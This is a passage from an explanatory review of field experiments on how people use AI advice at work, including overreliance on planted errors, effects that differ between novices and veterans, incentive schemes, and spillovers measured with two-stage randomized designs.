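The study tested a single case, chosen because the model would fail on it, so it can't show how often AI misleads consultants. Co-author Ethan Mollick writes in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that it was already difficult to find a task that skilled people would consistently do better than the AI. GPT-4 has since been far surpassed, and the researchers expect tasks to come within AI's abilities as new models appear. The 2023 figures are still useful evidence of how professionals behave when a fluent model is wrong about work they know well. Finding out how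 often that happens today would require new cases that a current model gets wrong.

### Physicians who read planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues deliberately put errors in some of the AI's suggestions. Their trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, 44 physicians diagnosed six invented patients after completing a 20-hour course on AI diagnosis. They could choose to consult GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received some with serious errors. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted the model.

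According to the healthcare newsletter AI-Rx, the flawed advice had errors in three of the six cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. The newsletter also reports a difference of 14 points rather than 11.6, presumably because of a statistical adjustment. If the groups did equally well on the three cases where both received sound advice, their accuracy on the other three differed by about 23 points.

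That gap measures more than overreliance, because the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without advice. If physicians alone would have scored 75%, good advice raised their score by about 10 points and bad advice lowered it by less than 2. If they would have scored 84% alone, nearly the whole gap is harm from bad advice. The trial shows that the quality of the advice strongly affected the scores of trained physicians who were free to ignore it, but researchers would need a group without advice to measure how much the bad advice lowered scores.

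Physicians still followed some wrong suggestions after taking the course, but all of them took it, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Three of the six suggestions were wrong, which is far more than a hospital would accept. Physicians who noticed the first error could have become more suspicious than usual, in which case the trial understates the danger of rare errors.

### Written reasons and job titles

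The retail allocators described earlier could see how a simple model worked and used this to argue against its advice. A language model's written reasons can instead persuade people to follow its advice, because they are already a finished argument. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 people screened 48 early-stage innovations. Some had no AI advice, some saw an AI's recommendation to pass or reject each innovation, and some also saw the AI's reasons.

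Across 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with its recommendation, and the effect was largest when it recommended rejection. Both AI groups, one given only the recommendation and the other also given written reasons, screened better than the group without AI when judged against experts' later in-depth assessments. But adding written reasons made people comply more without improving their selections. An organization looking for unusual ideas could easily miss this problem, since nobody follows up the ideas it rejects.

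What an organization calls its AI might also affect how closely people check its work. *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary draft by Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), reports an experiment in which 813 human-resources and finance managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with built-in errors. All the managers saw the same documents, but the researchers randomly attributed them to an AI tool, an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex.

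On average, the "AI employee" label had no significant effect on any main outcome. The headline finding comes from managers whose organizations already list AI agents on their organizational charts, as 23% did in the initial survey. The label lowered these managers' score for accuracy in finding errors by 16%, from 0.44 to about 0.37. With the label, they also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI.

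They also asked for an additional review more often, by 22 percentage points from a base of 50%. Wiles and colleagues interpret this as passing the work on. It could equally be good judgment, because the experiment paid managers for requesting a review when they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and these managers had caught fewer.

The subgroup probably contained about 190 managers, or roughly 60 per label. Organizations that put AI on their charts may also differ from others in unmeasured ways. The researchers checked company size, industry and managers' use of AI, and none of these produced the same pattern, but with no overall effect, the result needs repeating before a company changes its vocabulary. A company could learn more by randomizing whether a named manager is responsible for each document, because it can enforce that.

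### What reduces overreliance, and what it costs

Almost anything that makes people more skeptical of bad advice also makes them more skeptical of good advice. A remedy's net benefit can be calculated in the same way as the value of advice, using the change in each switch rate instead of the rate itself.

Suppose only the person is right in 5% of cases and only the AI is right in 20%. A warning label lowers the switch rate from 60% to 40% when the advice is bad and from 80% to 70% when it is good. The label reduces bad switches by twice as many points as good ones, but accuracy still falls by 0.20 × 0.10 − 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1 percentage point. Because cases where only the AI is right are four times as common as cases where only the person is, a remedy improves accuracy only if it lowers the switch rate by more than four times as many points for bad advice as for good. A trial that reports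 only a fall in overreliance therefore doesn't show whether accuracy improved.

**Paying people to think.** Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue that people overrely partly because checking costs effort that nobody pays for. In their model, a rational person accepts the AI's answer whenever:

AI's chance of being right ≥ person's chance of being right − (cost of effort ÷ stakes)

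The stakes are the reward for a correct answer plus the penalty for a wrong one. If a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one has no penalty, and someone would give up 1 penny to avoid the effort of solving the problem, they will accept advice from an AI that is up to 17 percentage points less accurate than they are. They would overrely on the AI even if they knew exactly how accurate they and the AI are.

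The researchers tested two bonuses with 180 people online, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. Under standard pay, every correct answer earned 6 pence. The flat bonus paid 3 pence for a correct answer and 3 more if the person had solved the image instead of accepting the AI's label. The targeted bonus paid 6 extra pence only on images where the AI's confidence was low. All three schemes had the same maximum payout.

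| | Standard pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Accepted it where the AI was better than people | 73% | 30% | 52% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Gave the AI's answer after choosing to solve | 17% | 45% | 32% |

People responded strongly to the money, but some gamed the flat bonus by choosing to solve an image themselves, then entering the AI's answer and collecting the extra pence. The targeted bonus led to less gaming, and accuracy on images where people tend to beat the AI was 57%, compared with 50% under standard pay. It also led people to reject more of the AI's good advice and to work more slowly. Multiplying the averages gives about 15.4 correct images in five minutes with the targeted bonus and 16.3 without it, so an employer that cares about output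 would have been worse off paying it.

The 1-point gain in accuracy is also less certain than Holstein and colleagues suggest. They report it as highly significant, but the standardized difference is only 0.09. In an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 people, a difference that small could easily arise by chance. Their method gives more weight to people whose answers varied less, which helps explain why the 13% in the table is lower than the acceptance rate they report for any of the three types of image. The fall in reliance is large enough to be credible despite these problems, but its exact size is uncertain.

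The Colombian trial offers encouraging evidence for requiring an initial judgment. Committees that had to decide before seeing the score settled more applications without a detectable rise in defaults, though they took longer over each application than committees without a score. But deciding first does not by itself teach people to recognize bad advice. The health workers in Kano wrote a full care plan before seeing the AI's recommendations and still filtered them poorly. An organization that randomizes when staff give their own answer could also plant errors in the advice, to test whether deciding first changes how staff respond to bad advice more than it changes how they respond to good advice.

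The evidence on training is discouraging, though it concerns training in how to use AI rather than practice in catching its mistakes. The BCG overview was the only randomized training in these studies, and consultants who received it did no better on the case that GPT-4 got wrong. A more promising version would have staff work through staged cases with planted errors and afterward tell them which errors they missed. Researchers could then test staff on new cases, including some with good advice, to check whether they had learned to tell good advice from bad or had only become more suspicious.

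**Showing advice selectively.** An organization that can predict where its AI will fail could withhold the advice there and lose little good advice. If BCG had withheld GPT-4 for the brand case, about 84% of consultants would have answered it correctly. But the researchers knew this case would defeat the model only because they had tested the model on it. Without such knowledge, the gain may be small, as it was with the best simple rule for when to show the Wisconsin bail score.

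The AI's own confidence is the obvious signal for deciding which advice to hide, provided someone has checked that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. A trial could randomize whether staff see low-confidence advice. It should also measure what happens in the high-confidence cases, because staff who know that the software hides doubtful advice may stop checking the advice it shows.

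## Finding out who gains and who loses from advice

An adviser that seems to have no effect may be helping half its users and harming the other half. Suppose novices are right in 60% of cases without advice and 66% with it, while veterans fall from 80% to 74% because the advice distracts them. If half the staff in each arm of the trial are novices, staff average 70% with or without advice. An organization that looked only at the average would drop the adviser, although it could gain by giving it only to novices.

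### Testing whether the effect differs

Researchers can test for such a difference with one regression that includes everyone in the trial:

outcome = β₀ + β₁ × advice + β₂ × veteran + β₃ × (advice × veteran) + error

"Advice" is 1 for people assigned to the advice arm and 0 for the others. "Veteran" is 1 for veterans and 0 for novices. The error term covers everything else that makes one person's result differ from another's.

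| Coefficient | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Average outcome for novices without advice | 60% |
| β₁ | Effect of advice on novices | +6 points |
| β₂ | Gap between veterans and novices without advice | +20 points |
| β₃ | Effect on veterans minus effect on novices | −12 points |

The effect on veterans is β₁ + β₃, or 6 − 12 = −6 points. Statisticians call β₃ the interaction between the advice and the trait. If β₃ is zero, advice has the same effect on both groups.

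Many researchers test the advice separately in each group and compare which results are significant. This can lead them to infer a difference between groups that the data don't support. Suppose advice raises accuracy by 5 points among novices and 3 among veterans, each with a margin of error of 4 points. Only the novices' gain is significant, but the difference between the two gains is 2 points, with a margin of error of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7, so the trial has found no evidence that advice affects the two groups differently.

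Differences between groups are also harder to detect than average effects. When the groups are equal in size and equally variable, the margin of error on β₃ is twice the margin on the average effect. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many people, and detecting a difference half that size takes sixteen times as many. Few trials of AI advice are large enough to detect such differences.

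Researchers should measure the trait before the trial starts, because advice can change anything they measure later. Comparing people who followed the advice closely with people who did not, for example, would bring back the volunteer problem. They should also name the traits in advance, because testing many traits, like testing many outcomes, can easily produce a significant result by chance.

Even a well-planned test doesn't show that the trait causes the difference, since nobody randomized who was a veteran. Veterans may also be older or handle harder cases, and either could explain why the advice affects them differently.

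### A business adviser in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a split of this kind in a trial with 640 small business owners in Kenya. About half of the owners, chosen at random, could consult an adviser built on GPT-4 through WhatsApp. An owner of a food stall or a poultry farm would ask a question and get three to five suggestions, with steps for carrying them out. The researchers warned owners that some of the advice might be wrong.

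The other owners received links to business-training guides from the International Labour Organization, with regular reminders to use them. Only one of the 640 owners later mentioned a guide when describing changes to the business, so the trial in effect compared the AI with almost no advice. The guides were still useful because owners who have received help may report better results to please the researchers, and giving something to both groups makes this less likely to distort the comparison.

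The main outcome combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit, which owners reported in three surveys before the trial and four in the two months after it began. This measures business performance rather than the quality of the owners' decisions. To study the decisions, the researchers asked owners to describe what they had changed.

The researchers registered three traits in advance: earlier business performance, gender and previous use of ChatGPT. Gender and ChatGPT use made no detectable difference to the effect of the advice, but the effect did differ between owners who performed above the median before the trial and those who performed below it.

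| | Effect in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All owners | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| Low performers | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| High performers | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 |
| High minus low | +0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 |

The average effect is halfway between a loss and a gain. The interval for the difference is nearly twice as wide as the interval for the average, as expected from the rule above.

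The published version of *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports a loss of nearly 10% for low performers and a gain of over 15% for high performers. The loss is more certain than the gain. Converting the intervals in the table to percentages gives a range of roughly a 3% to 13% loss for low performers, and a range from a 2% loss to a 30% gain for high performers. A few high performers earn far more than the rest, which makes the group's average hard to estimate. In the published abstract, the researchers therefore say only that high performers "may have benefited".

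The evidence that the two groups differ is fairly strong. Because Otis and colleagues tested three traits, they corrected the p-values with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among those declared significant. The method multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and divides the result by the p-value's rank, with the smallest ranked first. The p-value for earlier performance rose from 0.01 to 0.01 × 3 ÷ 1 = 0.03, so the difference remained significant.

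The result is less secure when the researchers measure performance on another scale. Their plan listed four versions of the outcome, and the two that used a transformation similar to a logarithm gave the weakest results. The researchers reject those two because the transformation exaggerates the importance of businesses that report zero revenue. That is a good reason, but it means the main results come from the more favorable versions.

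The choice of scale matters in any trial of this kind. If advice raised every business's profit by 10%, it would add more shillings to a large business's profit than to a small one's, so a regression in shillings would show an interaction between advice and business size, while a regression in percentages would not. But switching from shillings to percentages can't turn a gain into a loss, so it would not explain why the two Kenyan estimates have opposite signs.

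The figures also changed between drafts, although the owners were the same. In December 2023, Otis and colleagues reported a gain of just over 20% for high performers and a loss of roughly 10% for low performers. Two months later, the figures were just over 15% and about 8%. The difference between the groups was 0.27 standard deviations in the 2024 drafts and "over 0.20" in the published abstract. The direction never changed, but the precise percentages depend on analysis choices that the researchers revised.

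### Why the researchers blame the choice of advice

Otis and colleagues changed their explanation more than their estimates. In their February 2024 draft, they suggested that low performers did worse because they asked about harder problems, such as impending bankruptcy, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.10 when they compared owners). They later analyzed the messages differently and concluded that low and high performers had asked similar questions and received similar advice, but carried out different parts of it.

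They reached this conclusion by elimination. Low performers sent an average of 18.6 messages and high performers 15.5, on much the same topics. The researchers trained a model to predict an owner's group from the owner's questions. It was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. A model trained on the AI's replies did no better. Both groups also seemed to act on the advice, because words from the AI's replies were more likely to appear in their descriptions of what they had changed.

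Low and high performers did differ in the changes they made. Among low performers, 41% mentioned discounts or advertising without the AI, and the share was about 12 percentage points higher with it. Among high performers, the share was about 4.5 points lower with the AI, though that could be chance. The AI's effect on the share was therefore about 16 points lower for high performers than for low performers, with a 95% interval from 2 to 30 points. High performers were more likely to credit the AI with changes that suited their business, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café or finding another source of power during blackouts.

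The account is plausible, because a discount that doesn't attract enough extra customers lowers profit. But it is exploratory, and the seven measures the researchers chose in advance to explain the results, including management practices and innovation, showed no consistent pattern. Nobody randomized which suggestions owners carried out, so discounts may have caused the losses, or the AI may have harmed these businesses in some other way. The text models could also have missed modest differences, since the interval for the first model's accuracy runs from 42% to 58%.

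A follow-up trial could give every owner the AI and give a random half help choosing among its suggestions. If the help improved results mainly for low performers, that would support the researchers' explanation. In an article from Columbia Business School, co-author David Holtz says there is some evidence that human coaches can provide this kind of help.

### Customer-support staff and the opposite pattern

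*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known workplace study of a language model, found that the weakest workers gained most. It covered 5,172 people, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. An AI read each conversation and suggested replies, which staff could use, edit or ignore. Access to it raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by 15% on average, and by 30% for less skilled and less experienced staff. The most skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their chats declined a little.

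This study analyzes a staggered rollout, though people often describe it as an experiment. The company first ran a seven-week randomized pilot, but it included only 50 people, too few to analyze separately. It then gave the AI to more staff, mostly between November 2020 and February 2021. The researchers compared how each person's results changed after they got access with how other people's results changed over the same months.

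Comparing users with non-users directly would have exaggerated the AI's benefit. In an earlier version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues show that staff with the AI resolved 2.5 problems an hour, while staff who never had it resolved 1.7. But the staff who got the AI were already resolving 2.0 before they had it. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers estimated a gain of 0.30 problems an hour.

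Sorting staff by their past results also places some people in the lowest fifth because they had a bad few months, and they will tend to improve with or without an AI. In a randomized trial, this rebound is the same in both arms and cancels out. In a staggered rollout, it cancels out only if the comparison group includes people who had just had an equally bad spell. The results by experience are reassuring because luck doesn't affect how long someone has been in the job. Staff with less than a month in the job gained 46% relative to equally new colleagues without the AI, while those with more than a year had no detectable gain.

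This study mostly measures output. Chats handled per hour rose by about 14%. The share of problems resolved rose by only 1.3 percentage points, from 82%, and that increase was significant only at the 10% level, so the average gain was mostly in speed. But the newest staff also resolved a larger share of problems and had more satisfied customers, so some of their gain probably came from better decisions about what was wrong and how to fix it.

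### What happened when the AI went down

The AI sometimes failed for a few minutes or hours, which gave the researchers a rough test of what staff had learned. During these outages, staff still finished chats faster than they had before they used the AI. The improvement was small after one month of use and larger after three. Staff who had at first followed its suggestions closely improved, while those who had mostly ignored them did not.

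This suggests that using the AI improved people's skills, whereas some of the experiments described earlier found losses of skill. But the outage estimates are noisy and oddly large. Compared with before the AI was introduced, chats were 10% to 15% shorter when it was working and 15% to 25% shorter when it was down. There is no obvious reason why losing the AI would make people faster, so the chats during outages were probably different, perhaps easier. People also chose how closely to follow the AI, and those most eager to learn may have followed it most closely.

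The data may allow a better test. An outage often affected only some staff, such as those who logged in after a crash, so researchers could compare them with colleagues who still had the AI in the same hour. To measure learning, researchers would also need people who had never had the AI.

A later field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba also found effects that continued after the advice stopped. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that customer-service staff with an AI assistant responded faster and took a larger part in the conversation, even in later stages when the assistant was no longer active. This suggests that staff weren't only pasting in the AI's text, but it isn't clear evidence of learning either, because they may have benefited from a better start to the conversation.

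### Three explanations for the opposite results

The support staff had a narrower task, such as helping a customer who could not log in, and the AI suggested what to say next. Otis and colleagues argue that when a task is this narrow, the AI's suggestions tend to be mostly good or mostly bad, so choosing among them matters little. The BCG consultants described earlier had a task of each kind, one that suited GPT-4 and one on which it misled them. A business owner, by contrast, can ask about anything and receives a mixture of good and bad ideas. The average Kenyan owner got about two dozen suggestions and had to work out which were worth trying.

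Feedback also came at different speeds. A support chat lasted about 40 minutes, and by the end the employee often knew whether the suggestion had worked, so someone who had accepted a bad suggestion could do better in the next chat. An owner who cut prices might wait weeks to see the effect on profit, and could not easily tell it apart from the effect of a slow season. If slow feedback was the problem, low performers might have recovered after the two months the trial covered.

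The third possibility is that the results differed because the advice came from different sources. The support company's AI had learned from past chats, labeled to show which problems were resolved and which employees were top performers. It could therefore pass on the best staff's methods to novices, while the best staff got back what they already knew. Low performers' messages did become more like those of high performers after the AI arrived. The Kenyan adviser was ordinary GPT-4 with written instructions about small businesses in Kenya, and nobody had trained it on what the country's most successful owners did.

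All three explanations fit, and we can't separate them by comparing two studies. The studies also differed in country, AI model, design and outcome. "Low performer" meant different things in the two studies. A slow support worker lacks skill, while an owner with low profits may be capable but have a poor location or too little money to invest.

One company could test the explanations separately by randomizing the factor behind each. To test the source of advice, it could randomly assign staff to either a general model or a version trained on its best workers' decisions. To test feedback, it could send a random half of staff a daily report on which of the suggestions they accepted had turned out well. In each case, the regression would show whether the change helped low performers more than high performers. The company would learn more from a trial that varied only one of these factors than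 from another comparison between different workplaces.

### Randomizing teamwork, fit and guidance

Researchers can randomize the conditions in which people use an AI instead of comparing people who already differ. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in 2026, reports such a trial at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. In a one-day online workshop, 791 employees developed ideas for their own business units, such as new products or packaging. They worked alone or in pairs of one research specialist and one commercial specialist, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Experts who did not know who had used the AI then rated the proposals.

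| | Quality compared with one person without AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Two people without AI | +0.24 |
| One person with AI | +0.37 |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 |

The AI significantly raised the quality of individuals' proposals, while its effect on pairs, about 0.15, could be chance (p = 0.24). These results don't establish that AI helps individuals more than pairs, because the 95% interval for the difference, roughly calculated from the published standard errors, runs from individuals gaining 0.55 more to pairs gaining 0.10 more. If the difference is real, teamwork caused it, because the researchers randomized who worked in a pair.

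The AI also narrowed a difference between professions. Research staff working without the AI tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but both produced more balanced proposals when they used it. The ratings measure output, and nobody yet knows whether the products would sell. The researchers separately examined which of their own ideas participants chose to develop, and found that the AI's benefit came mainly from better ideas, not better choices among them. That is consistent with the explanation for the Kenyan results, where owners received plenty of ideas and the weaker owners apparently chose badly.

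Another approach is to adapt the AI to the user. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* concerns a field experiment in pharmaceutical sales on fitting an AI to people's thinking styles. To test this idea, a company could build one version for people who like to work through details and another for people who prefer an overall picture, then assign the versions at random. If fit matters, each group will gain more from its own version. If one version is better for everybody, the company does not need to test its staff's thinking styles. Comparing a tailored AI with no AI would not show whether fit matters, because the tailored one may just be a good tool. Sales would measure output in such a trial, while records of which doctors a salesperson chose to visit would come closer to measuring decisions.

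Guidance on where to use AI can matter as much as the AI itself. *Mapping AI into Production*, a 2026 working paper, reports a trial with 515 high-growth startups. The researchers randomized information instead of access to AI. Firms in one arm learned how other companies had reorganized their work around it. Those firms found 44% more uses for AI, mainly in product development and strategy. The number of uses is a measure of their decisions, but their output also rose. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and had 1.9 times the revenue of the other firms.

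The startup trial's gains in revenue were largest at the 90th percentile and above, but this differs from the Kenyan finding that strong businesses gained most. Otis and colleagues sorted owners by how they had done before the trial. The startup result compares firms near the top of each arm at the end of the trial, and those firms could have started near the bottom. It therefore shows that guidance produced more very successful firms, but an investor can't use it to predict which firms those will be. For that, the researchers would need to estimate an interaction between guidance and something they had measured at the start, such as each firm's earlier revenue.

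## Measuring effects on coworkers, customers and untreated cases

Giving one person AI advice can change the results of someone who never received it, which researchers call a spillover. An ordinary trial assumes there are no spillovers, because it uses the people without advice to estimate what would have happened without the AI. This assumption can fail in three main ways.

| Route | Example | What happens to people without advice | What a simple comparison does |
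|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and shared knowledge | A clinician tells colleagues about a dosing rule learned from the adviser | They improve, if the rule is good | Understates the benefit |
| Competition for a fixed resource | Advised applicants get jobs that others would have had | They do worse | Overstates the benefit |
| Changed workload | Advised clinicians order more tests, and the laboratory slows down | They wait longer, and so do the advised clinicians | Misses the cost, because both arms bear it |

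Advice can also reduce coworkers' workloads. At the Colombian bank described earlier, credit scores helped committees settle more applications, which left fewer for a busy regional manager. If the manager then handled all the remaining applications faster, comparing applications with and without scores would miss that benefit.

In a field experiment at the World Bank, described in *The Diffusion of Scientific Evidence on Generative AI*, Shaukat, Stegmann and Toma randomized whether senior or junior staff received research findings about generative AI. Colleagues engaged more with the material and remembered more of it when senior staff had received it. The material was not advice about particular decisions, but colleagues may well copy more in a trial that gives an AI adviser to senior staff than in one that gives it to junior staff.

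### Displacement and copying in numbers

Suppose 1,000 people compete for 500 jobs, so 50% succeed. A trial gives AI advice to a random half of them. Of the 500 people with advice, 275 get a job (55%), and of the 500 without it, 225 do (45%).

In the trial, 1,000 people competed for 500 jobs and half of them got advice. The measured gain was 10 percentage points because the success rate rose 5 points among advised people and fell 5 points among the others. If everyone got the advice, there would still be only 500 jobs and 50% would succeed, the same as without any advice. A larger trial would only measure the misleading 10 points more precisely. The same can happen wherever staff allocate a fixed resource, such as investigators' time at a child protection agency.

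When clinicians without an AI adviser copy colleagues who have one, a trial can understate the adviser's effect. Suppose clinicians make the right decision in 50% of cases if nobody in their clinic has the adviser, and in 60% if they have it themselves. Suppose also that when half the clinicians in a clinic have it, the other half learn enough from them to reach 56%. Comparing the two groups would show a gain of 4 points, although giving everyone the adviser would raise accuracy by 10. Copying can also hide harm, because bad advice that spreads to the control group makes both groups' decisions worse.

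### Randomizing the share of people who get advice

A two-stage design can separate these effects. Researchers first randomize the share of people in each office who will get advice, then randomize which people get it. The table shows what they would find in the two examples if they gave advice to nobody in some offices, half the people in others, and everyone in the rest.

| Effect | Comparison | Jobs | Clinics |
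|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | People with advice against people without it, in half-advised offices | 55 − 45 = +10 | 60 − 56 = +4 |
| Spillover on people without advice | Those people in half-advised offices, against offices with no advice | 45 − 50 = −5 | 56 − 50 = +6 |
| Total, when half have advice | Advised people in half-advised offices, against offices with no advice | 55 − 50 = +5 | 60 − 50 = +10 |
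| Spillover on people with advice | Fully advised offices, against advised people in half-advised offices | 50 − 55 = −5 | 60 − 60 = 0 |
| Total, when everyone has advice | Fully advised offices, against offices with no advice | 50 − 50 = 0 | 60 − 50 = +10 |

At any given share of people advised, the total effect on those people is the direct effect plus the spillover on people without advice. An ordinary trial within one office measures only the direct effect. An organization deciding whether to give everyone the adviser needs the estimate in the last row of the table.

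Measuring these spillovers requires many offices because most of the comparisons are between offices. Suppose success rates vary between offices with a standard deviation of 5 points, for reasons unrelated to the AI. With 10 offices where nobody gets advice and 15 where half the workers do, the margin of error on the spillover is about 4 points, however many people work in each office. The trial would miss a true spillover of 5 points about three times in ten.

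Very few trials of AI advice measure spillovers. Raji and Liu note that researchers have not yet widely used two-stage designs to study how people decide with algorithms. None of the workplace trials described earlier randomized the share of colleagues who had the AI. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds that most studies measure individual productivity and that evidence on teams is limited. It illustrates why this matters with one example, in which scientists who adopted AI published 67% more papers while the range of topics in AI research narrowed by about 5%.

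Even a large trial may have too little variation in coworkers' access to AI to detect effects on teams. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) examined whether Microsoft's Copilot assistant affected workers differently when more of their close colleagues had access to it. The share of coworkers with access was not randomized and averaged only 37% in the teams with the most access, and the researchers caution that they may have been unable to detect team-level effects. A two-stage design, which randomly assigns each team a share and then randomly selects workers within the team, could have given Copilot to nearly everyone in some teams.

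### Job seekers in Denmark

The best measurement of spillovers from algorithmic advice comes from a trial that advised individual job seekers, not firms. Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023, *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*) varied what 92,098 unemployed people saw on the Danish employment service's website, which they had to visit at least once a week.

One group saw the number of nearby vacancies in the occupations they had listed. Another saw up to three alternative occupations, which a simple algorithm chose mainly by counting the moves that unemployed people from the same occupation had made. A third group saw both, and the control group saw only general information about the website.

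The researchers randomly chose 10 of the country's 98 municipalities to have no advice, 44 to have advice for 60% of job seekers and 44 to have it for 90%. They then randomized individuals within each municipality. Because people also look for work in neighboring municipalities, the researchers calculated the share of advised people in each municipality and its neighbors combined. This local share ranged from 10% to 91%. They then estimated:

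outcome = α × advice + γ × local share + δ × (advice × local share) + personal characteristics + error

Here α is the effect of advice on someone when almost nobody else nearby has it. The spillover on the control group as the local share goes from 0 to 100% is γ, and the spillover on advised people is γ + δ. For earnings over the following year, the estimates for people who saw recommended occupations were:

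| Quantity | Danish kroner |
|---|---|
| Gain from advice when almost nobody else has it (α) | +18,412 |
| Spillover on the control group (γ) | +7,915 |
| Spillover on advised people (γ + δ) | −18,283 |
| Total effect when everyone has advice (α + γ + δ) | +129 |

Average earnings were about 146,000 kroner, so the initial gain of 12.6% almost disappears at full deployment. The 129 kroner estimate is very imprecise, because α alone has a margin of error of about 8,400 kroner and the calculation extrapolates linearly beyond the highest local share in the trial. But the regional results are consistent with it. Either kind of advice alone raised working hours and earnings by 8.5% to 9.5% in regions where no more than half of job seekers had advice, while advised people did no better than the control group in regions where more than three-quarters had it.

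An ordinary analysis, which ignores the local share, would have missed this pattern. When Altmann and colleagues ran one, they found that vacancy information raised earnings by 1.9% after a year and that recommendations had no significant effect. A pilot covering a small share of job seekers would have been even more misleading, because it would have shown a large gain that would disappear under full deployment.

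The people who lost out were other advised job seekers, unlike in the example with 500 jobs. The control group did slightly better as more people around them got advice, though that could be chance (p = 0.08). Gautier, Muller and colleagues, in *Estimating Equilibrium Effects of Job Search Assistance*, reported the more familiar effect in an earlier Danish program, where people who did not take part found jobs more slowly after the program began in their region. That program did not provide algorithmic advice, and the researchers compared trends between regions without randomizing the share of participants.

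Altmann and colleagues think advised people competed for the same jobs because those with similar profiles received similar advice. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the pattern itself. As the local share rose from 0 to 100%, the estimated number of applications per vacancy in the occupations people applied to rose by only about 20% for those with recommendations, while it fell by about 60% for the control group. This is stronger evidence that advised people reduced competition for the control group than that they increased it among themselves. The change in behavior was also small for such a large gain in earnings. Recommendations raised the share of applications that went to recommended occupations by 0.6 percentage points, from 26.5%.

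The large gain at low local shares also depends on a limited set of places. No municipality had a planned share between 0 and 60%, so the advised people in low-share areas lived next to one of the 10 municipalities without advice. If jobs were unusually easy to find in those areas, the estimate would be wrong. The researchers checked this using people who had been unemployed a year earlier, before the trial. They found no significant relationship between these people's later work or earnings and the share their area went on to receive.

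I trust the warning about scale more than the exact percentages. It also matters for interpreting other promising results. *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice* (Belot, Kircher and Muller, 2026) found that suggested occupations helped long-term unemployed people find stable jobs. An employment service would want to know how many people could get such suggestions before the benefit shrank.

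Altmann and colleagues propose limiting each kind of advice to the people it helps most. In low-share areas, recommendations raised working hours about four times as much for people whose usual occupations had few vacancies per job seeker as for others. Another possibility is to give similar people different recommendations. A trial could test this by randomizing how much recommendations vary within each region.

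### An assistant with company knowledge

An AI can change whom employees turn to for help. *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks* reports a randomized trial with 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. Some used an AI assistant customized with the company's knowledge, and the rest worked as usual.

After three months, employees with the assistant had become significantly more central in the firm's networks than the control group, meaning they had more connections with colleagues and exchanged knowledge more often. *Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI*, a secondary account in HCL Review, reports that these employees gained about 7.8 collaboration ties on average, compared with 1.1 in the control group.

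Technical support specialists became more central as sources of knowledge than sales staff did, while sales staff had the largest increase in the number of projects they carried out. Sales staff may have done this partly by asking specialists more questions. If so, the extra projects took up some of the specialists' time, which the firm could check by recording how long they spent helping others.

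More connections are not necessarily better, and counting them does not show whether colleagues without the assistant made better decisions. Spillovers can also affect the count because every connection involves two people. When someone with the assistant starts consulting a colleague without it, both gain a connection, so the difference between the arms understates the change. If people with the assistant turn to each other and away from colleagues without it, the difference overstates the change.

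The risk of copying between arms depends on whether the researchers randomized teams or individuals, and two versions of the paper differ on this. One says that they assigned 42 teams, while *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* says that they assigned members of 42 teams. If they assigned whole teams, close colleagues were mostly in the same arm. If they assigned individuals, people with and without the assistant worked side by side, and copying was more likely.

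AI may also weaken ties between colleagues. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) reports that using language models for work tasks reduces people's intentions to ask colleagues for help. The paper cites a 1986 study of Bell Labs, which found that star performers stood out for their networks of colleagues, not for greater cognitive ability. Intentions are weaker evidence than actual contacts, however. The effect may also depend on the type of assistant. One that has information about a company's projects may direct people to the right colleague, while a general one may replace the conversation. A firm could test this by randomly assigning each team one type and counting the questions that colleagues ask each other.

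### Products that share a warehouse

Products can compete for a fixed resource, as job seekers can. Suppose a warehouse holds 1,600 units, and customers want 100 units of each of 20 products. The old forecast is 80 units per product, and the new, correct forecast is 100. When orders exceed the warehouse's capacity, the company cuts each product's order by the same number of units.

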